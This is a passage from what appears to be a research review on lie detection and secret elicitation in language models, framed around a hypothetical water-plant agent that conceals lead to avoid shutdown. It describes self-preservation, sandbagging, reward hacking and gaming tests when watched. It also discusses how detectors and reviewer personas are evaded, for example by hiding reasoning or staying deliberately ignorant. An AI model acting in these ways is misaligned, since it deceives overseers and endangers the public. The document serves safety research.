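A smaller model then acted as the auditor. It was told what kind of secret to look for and was allowed one guess at the word or the gender and five at the coded instruction.

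| Technique | How well the auditor did when the model faced direct questions |
|---|---|
| Write the start of the model's reply | Over 90% on the instruction and the gender, poor on the word |
| Have the model write the user's next message | Over 90% on the instruction and the gender, poor on the word |
| Read the model's internal states | Some improvement on the instruction and the gender, poor on the word |
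| Add random noise to the activations | Little improvement |
| Show the model many examples of assistants giving up secrets | Little improvement |

Starting the model's reply for it works because a language model writes whatever is likely to come next. Training a model to keep a secret mostly teaches it to begin its answer with a refusal. If the auditor has already written an opening that leads up to the secret, the model is past the point where it would refuse, and the most likely next words are the secret itself. Having the model write the user's message probably works because the model learned to keep the secret only as the assistant. The secret word was an exception because training had strongly suppressed that one English word, and asking for it in another language helped.

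Internal states revealed less because a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so the secret leaves no trace in its activations. The plant's developers might therefore learn more by reading the agent's activations while it sets the chemical doses than while it denies that anything is wrong.

If the developers start the agent's reply with "The hazard I left out is", the agent will probably name a hazard whether or not there is one. All the models Cywiński and colleagues tested had a secret, and the auditor knew they did, so the experiment couldn't show how often this technique gets an admission from a model that has no secret.

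### Censored models

Models that are taught a secret for an experiment may hide it less well than models that learned to conceal things during ordinary development. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) therefore studies Chinese models whose developers trained them to censor political topics. When asked about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of the Uyghurs, these models often refuse or give false answers, but they occasionally answer correctly, so they must have the information.

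The researchers wrote 90 questions and had another model score the answers from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness. GPT-4.1 mini, which is not censored, scored 94.0.

| Model | Normal answers | Continuing an unfinished document | After 16 truthful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.3 | 82.6 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 27.1 | 75.6 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 42.8 | 62.9 | 66.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 17.2 | 34.8 | 25.8 |

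The unfinished document omitted the usual chat formatting. It showed a censored AI dodging the question, followed by a remark that a more objective AI would answer differently, and broke off where that answer would start. For the last column, the researchers filled the prompt with truthful answers the model had given on other subjects. Random chat also raised the scores, so a long conversation may weaken the censorship whatever its content.

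Starting the reply for Qwen3-32B raised its score only from 42.8 to 53.4, a smaller gain than with the purpose-built models, and having it write the user's message lowered the score to 37.9. A technique that does well on artificial secrets may therefore do badly on real ones. The unfinished document reduced the share of DeepSeek-R1's answers containing a falsehood from 37.6% to 5.6%, but none of the techniques removed every falsehood.

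Casademunt and colleagues also asked the two smaller models to judge their own answers. When they presented the answers as another model's work, Qwen3-32B distinguished true answers from false ones with a balanced accuracy of 0.86, and Qwen3-VL-8B with 0.83. When they asked the models directly whether they had just said anything inaccurate, the figures fell to 0.75 and 0.34. Qwen3-VL-8B scored worse than chance on the direct question because it reported inaccuracies more often after true answers than after false ones. The plant's operator might learn more by showing the report to a fresh copy of the agent as someone else's work, unless the copy protects its peer, as models did in the peer-preservation experiments.

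### Honesty fine-tuning

Developers can also train a model further on examples of honesty. In some examples, the prompt encourages the assistant to deceive and it answers honestly anyway. In others, the assistant has already deceived someone and admits it when asked. The model learns by copying the honest answers rather than by earning rewards, so nothing penalizes an admission.

In Casademunt and colleagues' tests, this training raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 17.2 to 40.2, more than any other technique did. It raised Qwen3-32B's score less, from 42.8 to 52.0. Over ten attempts at each question, the smaller model gave 73% of the relevant facts, up from 26%. The training examples were unrelated to the censored topics, so the model must already have known these facts. According to *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a summary of research at Anthropic, similar training raised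 honesty from 27% to 65% across five settings in which models said things they believed to be false.

It is less clear that the training teaches honesty. Ordinary chat examples also made the censored models more truthful, perhaps by weakening the censorship. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* describes training models on either true or false answers and then testing them on the same censored questions. Both kinds of training changed the models' behavior by the same amount. If fine-tuning mainly disrupts a habit of concealment, it may have little effect on an agent that conceals lead because it expects to be shut down if it reports honestly.

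### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that rewards a model for confessing honestly. After GPT-5 Thinking answers, it receives a request for a confession, in which it lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one and notes any doubts. A second model scores the confession only for honesty. That score has no effect on the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated on a test and admits it keeps the reward for cheating and earns another for the admission.

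In tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in 4.4% of runs on average. OpenAI defines this as a share of all runs, including those in which the model did nothing wrong. If the model misbehaved in 20% of runs, for example, it would have failed to confess in 22% of those.

In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why a model might cheat on the task but not in the confession. Suppose it has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of fooling the judge with a fake solution, so cheating has the higher expected reward. It might also have a 50% chance of fooling the judge with a false confession, but an honest one is easy to write and check because the model can point to the trick it used. If the judge accepts honest confessions more than half the time, confessing honestly has the higher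 expected reward.

OpenAI tested this by training a model to write sentences of set lengths, using a judge that was bad at counting words. The model learned to fool the judge by labeling sentences with the required word count, whatever their real length. The same judge scored the confessions, yet by the end of training the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

This argument works for the plant agent's conduct when there is evidence, such as an entry in the dosing log. It works less well for the lead. The judge sees several hundred normal readings, so it might accept an all-clear 95% of the time. Because it can't follow the chemistry, it might accept only 60% of correct arguments that the water contains lead. The agent would then earn more by concealing the lead, even though the reward is meant only for honesty.

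OpenAI reports that nearly all the missed confessions came from real confusion, for instance about ambiguous instructions. That is encouraging, but it also means the tests contained few attempts to hide anything, so they provide little evidence of how confession training would affect a model that was trying to hide something.

In one test, the model did read a threat that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to fail on purpose. Confession training made full admissions more common on most tests but apparently less common on this one. Barak and colleagues found that in the failed confessions, the model usually admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay under the limit. They regard most of these cases as borderline. Gerson and Aditya's experiments with a similar threat suggest that a model may fail on purpose because it thinks the developers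 want it to. Still, the confessions left out the motive, which an operator would most want to know when deciding whether to trust the agent.

### A second persona

A model that has learned to deny its faults may keep denying them no matter how developers reward it for confessing. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a second persona to confess. This persona is stored in a small set of extra weights that are turned on only after the main model answers. It reviews the answer, drawing on the main model's internal states, and passes or fails it. The software then deletes the review, so the main model never sees it.

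The second persona learns by copying reviews written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and nothing penalizes it for finding fault. Dietz and colleagues recognized that it might learn to say what an outside reviewer would say, as a human simulator does. They therefore showed Claude one answer to a neutral prompt and another to a prompt designed to bring out bad behavior, and Claude knew which was which, as an outsider wouldn't. This helps, but the persona could still learn to say what a reviewer with that information would conclude. Friedl and colleagues' Theorem 5.2 suggests that even perfectly accurate reviews would not rule this out.

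The main test used a Llama model that had learned to exploit invented flaws in its reward system and to deny doing so. For example, it might add population figures whenever it mentioned a country, because it had learned that this would raise its score.

| Reviewer | Exploitative answers caught | Clean answers cleared |
|---|---|---|
| The same model without the second persona | 0% | 100% |
| An ordinary Llama model | 46.1% | 98.3% |
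| The second persona | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The ordinary Llama model had never learned about the invented flaws, so it could only look for oddities in the text. The second persona did much better and often described the flaw that the main model had exploited, which is good evidence that it drew on the main model's knowledge. A version trained without examples of reward cheating did about as well.

However, these results come from versions that reprocessed the conversation with the extra weights switched on, which slightly changes the activations. Versions that kept the original activations had balanced accuracies of only 0.85 and 0.87. In addition, the test concerned habits stored in the model's weights, while any knowledge of this week's lead is in the activations. Reprocessing the same sensor readings might reproduce the inference about lead, but the test doesn't show this.

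The second persona is also open to manipulation. An automated tool got it to pass harmful answers after about four attempts on average. Adding one sentence to the instructions protected a Qwen version through 50 attempts but made no difference to a Gemma version. The plant agent writes the text that the second persona reviews, so it could try to manipulate the persona in a similar way.

Dietz and colleagues hope that a main model's reasons for deceiving people won't carry over to a persona with separate goals, but they haven't tested this on models that pretend to share their developers' values. At the plant, the operator would shut down the main model and the persona together, so an aversion to shutdown might well carry over.

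### A model that argues against shutdown

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to argue against shutting down or replacing AI systems, but only when its prompt indicated that nobody would review its answers. In one training example, a manager asks for help announcing that the company will drop an AI tool to save money. The assistant estimates the hidden costs and suggests that the manager reconsider. A control model learned to help with such requests whether or not anyone was reviewing its answers.

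The researchers made ten attempts to get each model to disclose this behavior, with 100 samples per attempt. In some attempts they wrote the start of the model's reply, and in others they had it complete a document about an AI assistant's known faults. The model disclosed the behavior no more often than the control did, so an auditor could not use an admission to tell which model had made it. A model with no bias against shutdown can also finish a sentence that begins by admitting to that bias.

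Limited-parameter fine-tuning did distinguish the model with the hidden behavior from the control. The researchers trained each model on 450 examples of an assistant openly arguing against shutdown, but allowed only a small, random share of the weights to change. A model that already has the tendency should need less change to show it everywhere. With 5% of the weights free to change, the model with the hidden behavior learned to argue openly against shutdown faster than the control. The share has to be intermediate for the models to differ, because neither learns the behavior when too few weights can change and both learn it easily when too many can.

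The method also worked on a behavior nobody had planted in Qwen3.6-35B, which sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. With only 5% of the trainable weights free to change, these false claims reached 64% of their level with all of them free. The figure was 0% for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which an earlier search had failed to provoke.

At the plant, this method could suggest that the agent tends to conceal hazards, but it couldn't show whether there is lead in the water this week. Developers would also need examples of the behavior they suspect, and Kane and colleagues have not established how often the method gives a wrong result. Its advantage is that the agent can't defeat it just by denying everything, because the method measures how quickly a model learns.

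### What the models had at stake

An agent with an existence-sensitive policy might disclose a hazard only when disclosure doesn't affect whether it is shut down. In confession training, such an agent would admit everything and earn the same reward as an honest one. But in operation, the operator reads the confession and usually shuts the agent down if it mentions lead, so the agent has the same reason to lie in the confession as in its morning report.

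| Experiment | What the training encouraged | Penalty for admitting a fault? | Could disclosure affect the model's shutdown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with a secret | Denial | Trained not to disclose | No |
| Censored models | Censorship of some topics | Trained not to disclose | No |
| Honesty fine-tuning on censored models | Copying honest answers | No | No |
| Confessions | Honest confessions | No, admission earned a reward | Not directly; in one test, a high score would prevent deployment |
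| Second persona | Copying accurate reviews | No | No |
| Limited-parameter fine-tuning | Copying the suspected behavior | No | No, although shutdown was the subject |

Only the confession test with the 50% limit came close to giving the model a stake, and there the threat depended on its score, not on what it confessed. The other results show that models can disclose what they have denied when doing so has no consequences for them.

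The operator could promise to correct the dosing and leave the agent running if it admits that lead is present. For the earlier agent, which values shutdown at 5, concealing the lead is worth 8.6, and an honest report that usually leads to shutdown is worth 5.5. If the promise cuts the chance of shutdown after an honest report to 10%, honesty is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 9.5, so the agent does better by telling the truth. But if the new dosing schedule reduces the value of continued operation from 10 to 8, honesty is worth only 7.7, and the agent conceals the lead again. The agent would also have to believe the promise, and the operator would have to keep it even if the admission showed that the agent was too dangerous to run.

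Writing the beginning of the agent's reply for it, or giving it an unfinished document to complete, may be less sensitive to the stakes because neither technique relies on the agent choosing to confess. These techniques might work on an agent that has learned to refuse certain questions, but fail on one that considers the consequences of what it writes in any format.

Researchers could find out by testing confessions, as well as reports, for existence-sensitivity. If an agent that had concealed the presence of lead confessed only when it expected not to be shut down afterward, the technique would be of little use to an operator who needs to act on the answer.

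## How well detection works when a model disbelieves what it says

To test whether a technique can expose a lying agent, researchers need a model that disbelieves what it says. Many of the models they have used may not meet this condition. If developers train a model to say that the sky is green, it might still believe that the sky is blue, and so be lying. But the training might instead have changed its belief, or taught it to write "green" by reflex, without any belief about the sky. A lie detector that doesn't flag the statement has missed a lie in the first case, but is correct in the other two.

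In *Did you lie?*, Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known flaw. For most families, they found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. The creators of three families had checked only that the models behaved deceptively. One of these teams wrote that its models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging", meaning deliberately underperforming.

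The strongest case was Cywiński's model that conceals the user's gender. But when Cooney and colleagues gave it new tasks in which gender mattered, the version meant to believe the user was a woman still assumed the user was a man 23% of the time.

### Proving a belief is itself lie detection

To show that a model is lying, researchers need a way to find out what it believes, and any method that does this is already a lie detector. They can therefore build tests only from lies that at least one method can expose, and these may be easier to detect than the rest.

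Suppose the developers of the water plant want to test a new probe on an agent that conceals lead. Before they can label an all-clear report as concealment, they have to show that the agent knew about the lead. They can do this if its chain of thought mentions lead. Otherwise, they can't distinguish concealment from an honest mistake, so they leave the report out. As a result, they test the probe only on concealment that is already visible in the agent's chain of thought.

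Cooney and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence for a belief and think that none is enough alone:

- **Behavior.** The model states the belief or acts on it in another situation. The plant agent might quietly add a chemical that keeps lead in the pipes. However, a belief that guides one action may be absent when the model answers a question.
- **Internal states.** A tool such as an activation oracle finds the belief in the activations. These tools are still unreliable.
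- **Origin.** The model read the fact in its prompt or learned it in training. It may not have accepted the fact, especially if it was implausible.

Confessions from some models are also weak evidence. Llama 3.3 70B, on which many model organisms are based, said it had a hidden objective before it was trained to have one. When asked about four flaws it hadn't been trained to have, it claimed to have them in 17.5% to 20% of its answers. Two newer Qwen models did so in at most 2.5% of theirs.

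### Thirteen models that lie about themselves

Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 model organisms of their own from two Qwen models with 27 billion weights each. Between them, the organisms had seven hidden behaviors:

- avoiding requests that could increase animal suffering;
- praising work uncritically if the user seemed to be an Anthropic researcher;
- making up academic citations about AI safety;
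- subtly promoting itself over other AI models;
- treating the user as a woman;
- treating the user as a man;
- deliberately failing math questions in English.

To create each organism, the researchers gave the original model a prompt describing the behavior and recorded its reasoning and answers to about 2,000 questions. Another model made small corrections. They then trained the original model on this material without the prompt, so that it learned to behave this way unprompted.

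The organisms reason openly about their behavior in the chain of thought but deny it in their answers. For example, one that believes the user is a woman uses feminine forms when it translates her account of a trip to the bakery into French. If she asks whether it knows her gender, it reasons that it knows but should deny it, then tells her it has no information.

The researchers kept only the answers in which the chain of thought clearly showed the belief. This evidence was not conclusive, because they had trained the organisms on examples of such reasoning, and a model might learn to write it without believing it. They therefore set new tasks that made the belief relevant without mentioning it. The gender organisms based on the older Qwen model behaved as intended in 60% of cases, and those based on the newer one did so in 78%. The organisms that fail at math reasoned about underperforming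 on 94% of new problems, which included one disguised as a puzzle from a hedge-fund interview.

### Four detectors on prompted and trained lies

The researchers tested four detectors, each of which uses different evidence:

| Detector | Evidence it uses |
|---|---|
| Reasoning judge | GPT-5.5 Pro reads the chain of thought and the answer, and rates from 0 to 10 how confident it is that the model lied |
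| Apollo probe | Activations while the model writes its answer |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations when the model says yes or no to "did you lie in the last message?" |
| Unrelated-questions classifier | How strongly the model leans towards yes or no on 50 questions that have nothing to do with the lie |

The training examples for the Did-You-Lie probe include models that confess to lying and models that keep lying. The probe therefore has to use something in the activations that distinguishes both from honest models, rather than the model's answer to its question.

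The researchers first tested the detectors on lies elicited by prompts. They gave 31 open models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion weights, trivia questions that each model could answer correctly under a neutral prompt. They then added one of 64 prompts that encouraged honesty or one of 64 that encouraged lying, for instance by applying pressure or setting up a role-play.

All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy, for example, was 0.64 on a small Qwen model and 0.94 on the much more capable GLM-5. This is some evidence that a model's honesty becomes easier to read from its internal states as the model improves. The judge scored 0.99 on Kimi K2.5 but only 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't write out its reasoning before answering, so the judge had little to read.

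The detectors that don't read the reasoning did much worse on the 13 organisms, whose lies came from training:

| Detector | Median balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Trained lies | Median AUROC, prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated-questions classifier | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

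Part of the fall comes from the threshold, which the researchers set so that each of these detectors flagged 1% of ordinary chat answers. Measured by AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, the Apollo probe still ranked a lie as more suspicious than an honest answer three times out of four, but at its threshold it separated the two hardly better than chance. Developers could set a better threshold if they had examples of the right kind of lie, but at the plant they would have no confirmed examples of an agent concealing lead.

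To separate the effect of training from the effect of the lie's subject, Cooney and colleagues also prompted an ordinary Qwen model to conceal the user's gender. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still scored about 0.5, so they failed on this type of lie whether the model was trained or prompted to tell it. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that training caused its lower score on the trained organisms. An agent that had learned during training to conceal hazards would be similarly hard for this probe to detect.

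#### Why the judge did better

The judge that reads the chain of thought had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained organisms. Cooney and colleagues attribute this partly to how they verified beliefs. Suppose an organism gives 100 false denials and its reasoning shows the belief in 60 of them. Verification keeps those 60 and discards the other 40. If the judge catches 54 of the 60, it has caught 90% of the verified lies. That figure excludes any lies among the discarded 40, all of which the judge might have missed.

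The same filter removes cases that are difficult for the probes, but a probe could still detect a lie from the activations when the reasoning doesn't reveal it. The researchers also didn't ask any of the models to keep incriminating thoughts out of their reasoning. A plant agent that wanted to avoid shutdown would have a reason to do so, at least if it expected the operator to read its reasoning.

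A fairer comparison would include lies that researchers had verified in some other way. They could simulate the plant and select the runs in which the agent added the chemical that keeps lead in the pipes, whether or not its reasoning mentioned lead. This test would have a different bias, because it would favor methods that detect beliefs the agent acts on.

#### A corrected result

The Apollo probe had looked much more reliable when Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced it in 2025, reporting that it caught at least 96% of lies while flagging only 1% of honest answers. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this result only by following the published code where it appeared to differ from the paper. The paper describes giving each answer an average score and choosing the threshold from those averages. The code instead chose the threshold from the scores of individual words and word fragments,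 pooled across all the answers.

With the threshold set as the paper describes, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies in the same set of role-playing scenarios, down from 96%. It would miss 268 of every 1,000 lies instead of 40. The probe itself had not changed, so a small error in setting a threshold can greatly change how safe a detector seems.

### Two hopes for lie detection

Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong hope for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector will be one auditing tool among several. Such a detector only has to be right fairly often, and it may even respond to something that accompanies lying, such as general misbehavior, rather than to lying itself, because investigators can follow up its flags in other ways. The strong hope is that a detector will support confident claims about what a model believes, such as that there is a 95% chance it doesn't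 believe it has a certain goal.

A detector that met the weak hope would be useful at the plant whenever the operator could check its flags. If it flagged an all-clear about lead, the operator could send a water sample to a laboratory. But suppose the agent has realized that a new additive produces a harmful by-product that no laboratory tests for. If the detector raises no flag and the operator leaves the agent running, the operator is assuming that the agent doesn't believe there is a hazard. The operator makes a similar assumption by overruling an alarm because the agent seems not to believe it. A safeguard against misreporting on hazards that nobody can check therefore needs a detector that meets the strong hope.

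Cooney and colleagues conclude that current methods are far from fulfilling the strong hope, but that the weak one remains plausible. Even on prompted lies and after extensive tuning, the best detector that didn't read GLM-5.1's reasoning had a balanced accuracy of only 0.91.

One argument for being content with the weak hope is that the aim is to prevent harm, whatever the model believes, and a model may have a bad goal without being aware of it. Developers could therefore look for bad behavior directly. This is sensible for behavior that people can recognize, such as tampering with a log. But if only the agent understands a dosing schedule's effects, developers would have to rely on its beliefs.

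### Lies of an unfamiliar kind

Detectors for the plant would have to recognize a type of lie that their developers could not collect examples of. Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues built Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers from open models, to test detectors on many types of lie. They found that existing detectors often did little better than chance, especially when the text of a conversation didn't reveal the lie.

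Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, used part of this collection to study what outside auditors need. They trained small neural networks to spot one type of lie and then tested them on three others:

| Type of lie | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Instructed deception (used for training) | Misstates whether a simple claim is true because its prompt tells it to deceive |
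| Convincing game | Claims the opposite of how it normally describes itself |
| Denied knowledge | Says it doesn't know the answer when a user states a harmful purpose |
| Changed choice | Picks a different answer, under pressure to avoid harm, from the one it normally gives |

With the most data and full access to the models' internal states, the detectors' average AUROC was 0.99 on instructed deception and 0.67 on the other types of deception. For Llama, AUROC fell least on the convincing game, whose prompts can also tell the model to lie. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the detectors had partly learned to recognize traces of the instruction to lie. Nobody would have given the plant agent such an instruction, so a detector that relied on those traces might miss its concealment.

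Training on more examples of the same lie didn't help the detectors with the unfamiliar types, and usually made them slightly worse once they could read internal states. On familiar lies, access to the layer closest to the output added 0.13 to the AUROC, and each deeper layer added at most 0.01. An auditor with 100 conversations and that one layer did better than one with 3,000 conversations and no internal states (0.92 against 0.90). But on changed choices, detectors with access to internal states did worse than those using only the probabilities of the words in the reply.

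On changed choices, the scores for Llama and Mistral fell to 0.49 and 0.47. Errors in the labels may explain some of this. The questions come from a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge. When Cooney and colleagues had another model review Llama's answers, it disagreed with the official answer in 34% of the cases labeled as lies. Where the official answer is wrong, a model that picks the right option gets marked as lying. But even if a third of the supposed lies were honest, a perfect detector would still have an AUROC of about 0.83, so label errors are unlikely to explain the whole drop.

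### Falsehoods told in character

A model told to play a conspiracy theorist will say that the Moon landing was faked. It's debatable whether this is a lie. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that a model playing a role might sincerely adopt the role's beliefs, and so not be lying by their definition. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, instead count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no reason to lie. They argue that a falsehood can do the same harm whatever produced it. At the plant, the lead would reach the taps even if the agent had only been playing a worker afraid of losing its job.

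The researchers gave three models 15 characters whose beliefs conflict with the facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from *1984*. They collected 8,916 answers, half in character and half from the ordinary assistant, and tested eight probes from earlier work.

Most of the probes did well at first. But every false answer followed a prompt that set up a character and every true one followed the ordinary prompt, so a probe could score perfectly by recognizing the prompt. The researchers then placed both answers to each question after the character's prompt. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

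| Probe | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the character's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Did-You-Lie | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| Apollo | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Cundy and Gleave's | 0.906 | 0.901 |
| New probe from the same study | 0.980 | 0.976 |

A score below 0.5 means the probe usually rated the false answer as more honest than the true one. Cundy and Gleave trained their probe on pairs of true and false answers to the same prompt, so it couldn't have learned to rely on the prompt.

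Some probes seem to have measured whether an answer followed instructions rather than whether it was honest. In one test, von Klinski and colleagues asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, then compared a correct answer in round brackets, "(13)", with a wrong answer in the requested format, "[11]". Almost all the earlier probes rated the wrong answer as more honest in this kind of test. Cundy and Gleave's probe scored 0.032 and the Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.141. The one earlier probe that did well scored zero on another test. At the plant, a probe with this flaw might rate a false all-clear as honest because the message followed the operator's template exactly.

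To keep the new probe from confusing obedience with truth, the researchers included training examples in which the prompt demands the wrong answer. The probe scored 1.000 on all three of their tests for such confusions, but they had designed its training with those confusions in mind, and there are probably others. With Gemma 4 31B, the Did-You-Lie probe passed all three tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

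### Models that suspect a test

All these results come from tests, and a model that can recognize a test, an ability called evaluation awareness, may behave differently during one. Cooney and colleagues warn that a capable model might tell obvious lies when it thinks someone is testing a lie detector and subtler ones in real use, which would make the detector seem more reliable than it is. They knew of no study that had tested this directly. Training a model against a lie detector can also teach it to evade the detector rather than stop lying.

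Recent models often consider whether they are in a test. Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of runs in one test before its release, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on tests by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for cases where the model acted on this possibility rather than only considering it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that these tools linked awareness of a test to a specific choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of how these choices would have differed if the model had not suspected a test.

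*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that its author calls very tentative. The experiment took a task that tempts models to cheat and added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed (57% to 53%).

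OpenAI's results suggest that a model's performance depends on what it thinks the test is for. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that telling agents only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference to their performance. Telling them what the evaluation measured substantially improved or worsened it, depending on whether the description was correct. This may explain the large effect on Fable 5.2, since the added line mentioned agent behavior as well as a benchmark.

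A plant agent that suspected a simulation was testing its honesty might report the lead there, then conceal it in the real plant. Developers would collect few lies from such an agent, and only from runs in which it hadn't recognized the test or hadn't cared, so they would be measuring the detector on an unrepresentative sample of the agent's lies. A probe might also learn to detect the agent's suspicion of a test instead of its dishonesty if the two always appeared together in training.

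The 0.82 score of the judge that reads the chain of thought may not hold for newer models, because it came from models whose reasoning openly stated what they were hiding. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving AI systems are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

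### Hazard reports and shutdown

None of these lie-detection tests was designed around hazard reports or a model's own shutdown. The 13 organisms come closest, since several of them deny their own misconduct, such as making up citations or failing math questions on purpose. But they were trained to deny it, and a denial has no effect on whether they keep running. The other tests used trivia, simple facts, dangerous knowledge, self-descriptions and the beliefs of invented characters.

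It's hard to predict whether lies about shutdown would be easier or harder to detect than other lies. An agent that compares the consequences of an honest report and a false one has to represent both, which might give a probe more to find than it would in a model trained to lie without making that comparison. But the agent would also have a reason to keep the comparison out of its chain of thought.

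Researchers could start with the faked profits in Lu and colleagues' experiment, because the evidence that those models knew their reports were false doesn't depend on their written reasoning. They could run detectors on those reports and on reports for the same years from runs without the threat of dismissal. To cover false alarms, they would also need a version that gives a model a reason to want dismissal.

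## How far elicitation would limit strategic misreporting

Suppose the plant's developers had a lie detector that worked fairly well on the agent's hazard reports. It would protect the town from misreporting only if four premises held:

1. The agent knows about the hazard.
2. Elicitation recovers what the agent knows, whatever the agent wants.
3. The operator acts on what elicitation recovers.
4. Misreporting is the only way the agent can steer the decision about shutdown.

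Each of these can fail while the other three hold. All the numbers for the plant are illustrations, not estimates for any real system.

### Hazards the agent doesn't know about

Elicitation can't recover knowledge the agent never had, as with the solvent upstream. A shutdown-averse agent can also avoid acquiring such knowledge. If it skips the calculation that would reveal the lead, it can honestly report no hazard, and even a perfect lie detector would not flag the report.

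Suppose, as before, that continued operation is worth 10 to the agent after an honest report and 9 after a lie, and that the operator shuts it down after 90% of reports of lead and 10% of all-clears. Let shutdown be worth 0. In a week with lead, the agent has three options:

- Finding the lead and reporting it is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1.
- Finding the lead and concealing it is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.
- Never looking for the lead is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.

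Not knowing about a hazard is the agent's best option even when nobody is checking for lies, and a lie detector makes only concealment less attractive. Better detection might therefore lead the agent to look for hazards less instead of reporting more of them. Training could produce this habit without any planning by the agent, if policies that notice fewer hazards run longer and so collect more reward.

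Developers can make it harder for the agent to remain ignorant of a hazard. They can ask it directly whether there is lead in the water, which may prompt it to do the calculation, and look through its logs for checks it has stopped running. They can also give it old readings from weeks when a laboratory found lead and see whether it notices. These measures work only for hazards that somebody has thought of.

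The agent may also be unaware of its own flaws. Cooney and colleagues think developers could probably train a model with bad goals that it wasn't aware of enough to report, even if it was honest. But they also give a reason to expect awareness in the worst cases, which is that a model may need to be aware of its goal in many contexts to carry out a sophisticated plan over many separate runs without getting caught. An agent that conceals lead for a year and adjusts its doses on sampling days probably has to represent what it is doing. If the agent has merely learned to overrate the safety of its own dosing schedules, it need not be aware of this, and it would answer questions about its conduct honestly but wrongly.

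### Knowledge the agent tries to hide

Existing detectors are much worse at catching lies that models learned in training than lies that a prompt asked for. Cooney and colleagues did not test their detectors on models trained to evade them. They propose contests in which one team trains models to lie and another tries to catch them. But the team training the liars would have much less computing power and data than a leading AI company, so its models might be easier to catch than that company's.

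*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studies what happens when a lie detector influences training. Its dataset has 65,000 questions, each with background facts, a true answer and a false one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children because of a faulty filter, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The false answer is that nothing has, which conceals a hazard.

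A true answer was worth 1 point, a lie that the detector missed was worth 2, and a lie that it caught was worth −1. If the detector catches a share t of all lies, the average lie earns

2 × (1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

which is less than 1 whenever t is above one-third. Honesty should then have been the better policy. But when Cundy and Gleave used a reinforcement learning method that lets a model try several answers and learn from their scores, the models mostly lied unless the detector caught more than about 70% of lies.

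The likely explanation is that the detection rate, t, was an average over the lies in the data set, and the models learned to tell the kinds of lie that the detector missed. One model trained with a detector that caught 57% of lies lied in 93% of its answers, and the detector missed nearly all of those lies. With a detector that caught 95%, only 8% of the trained model's answers were lies.

The model was also more likely to end up honest when training penalized it more heavily for moving away from its starting point, which was already fairly honest. Training on fixed pairs of answers, which gives the model little chance to explore, had the same effect. With that method, lies stayed below 25% of answers at realistic detection rates.

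The detector in this experiment read the original model's activations as that model processed each answer, so the trained models could evade it only through their choice of words. A model that could also change the activations a detector reads might have more ways to evade it. If the plant's developers test a detector on lies they wrote themselves, it may catch a much larger share of those than of the lies the agent chooses.

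### What the operator does with a flag

Even a correct flag is useless if the operator ignores it. Conitzer points out that if shutdown is left to people, they must judge well when an AI system should stop and then act on that judgment. They may find the system hard to assess, or be tempted to keep using it for its benefits. For example, a town that has saved money by laying off its human crew has a reason to explain flags away.

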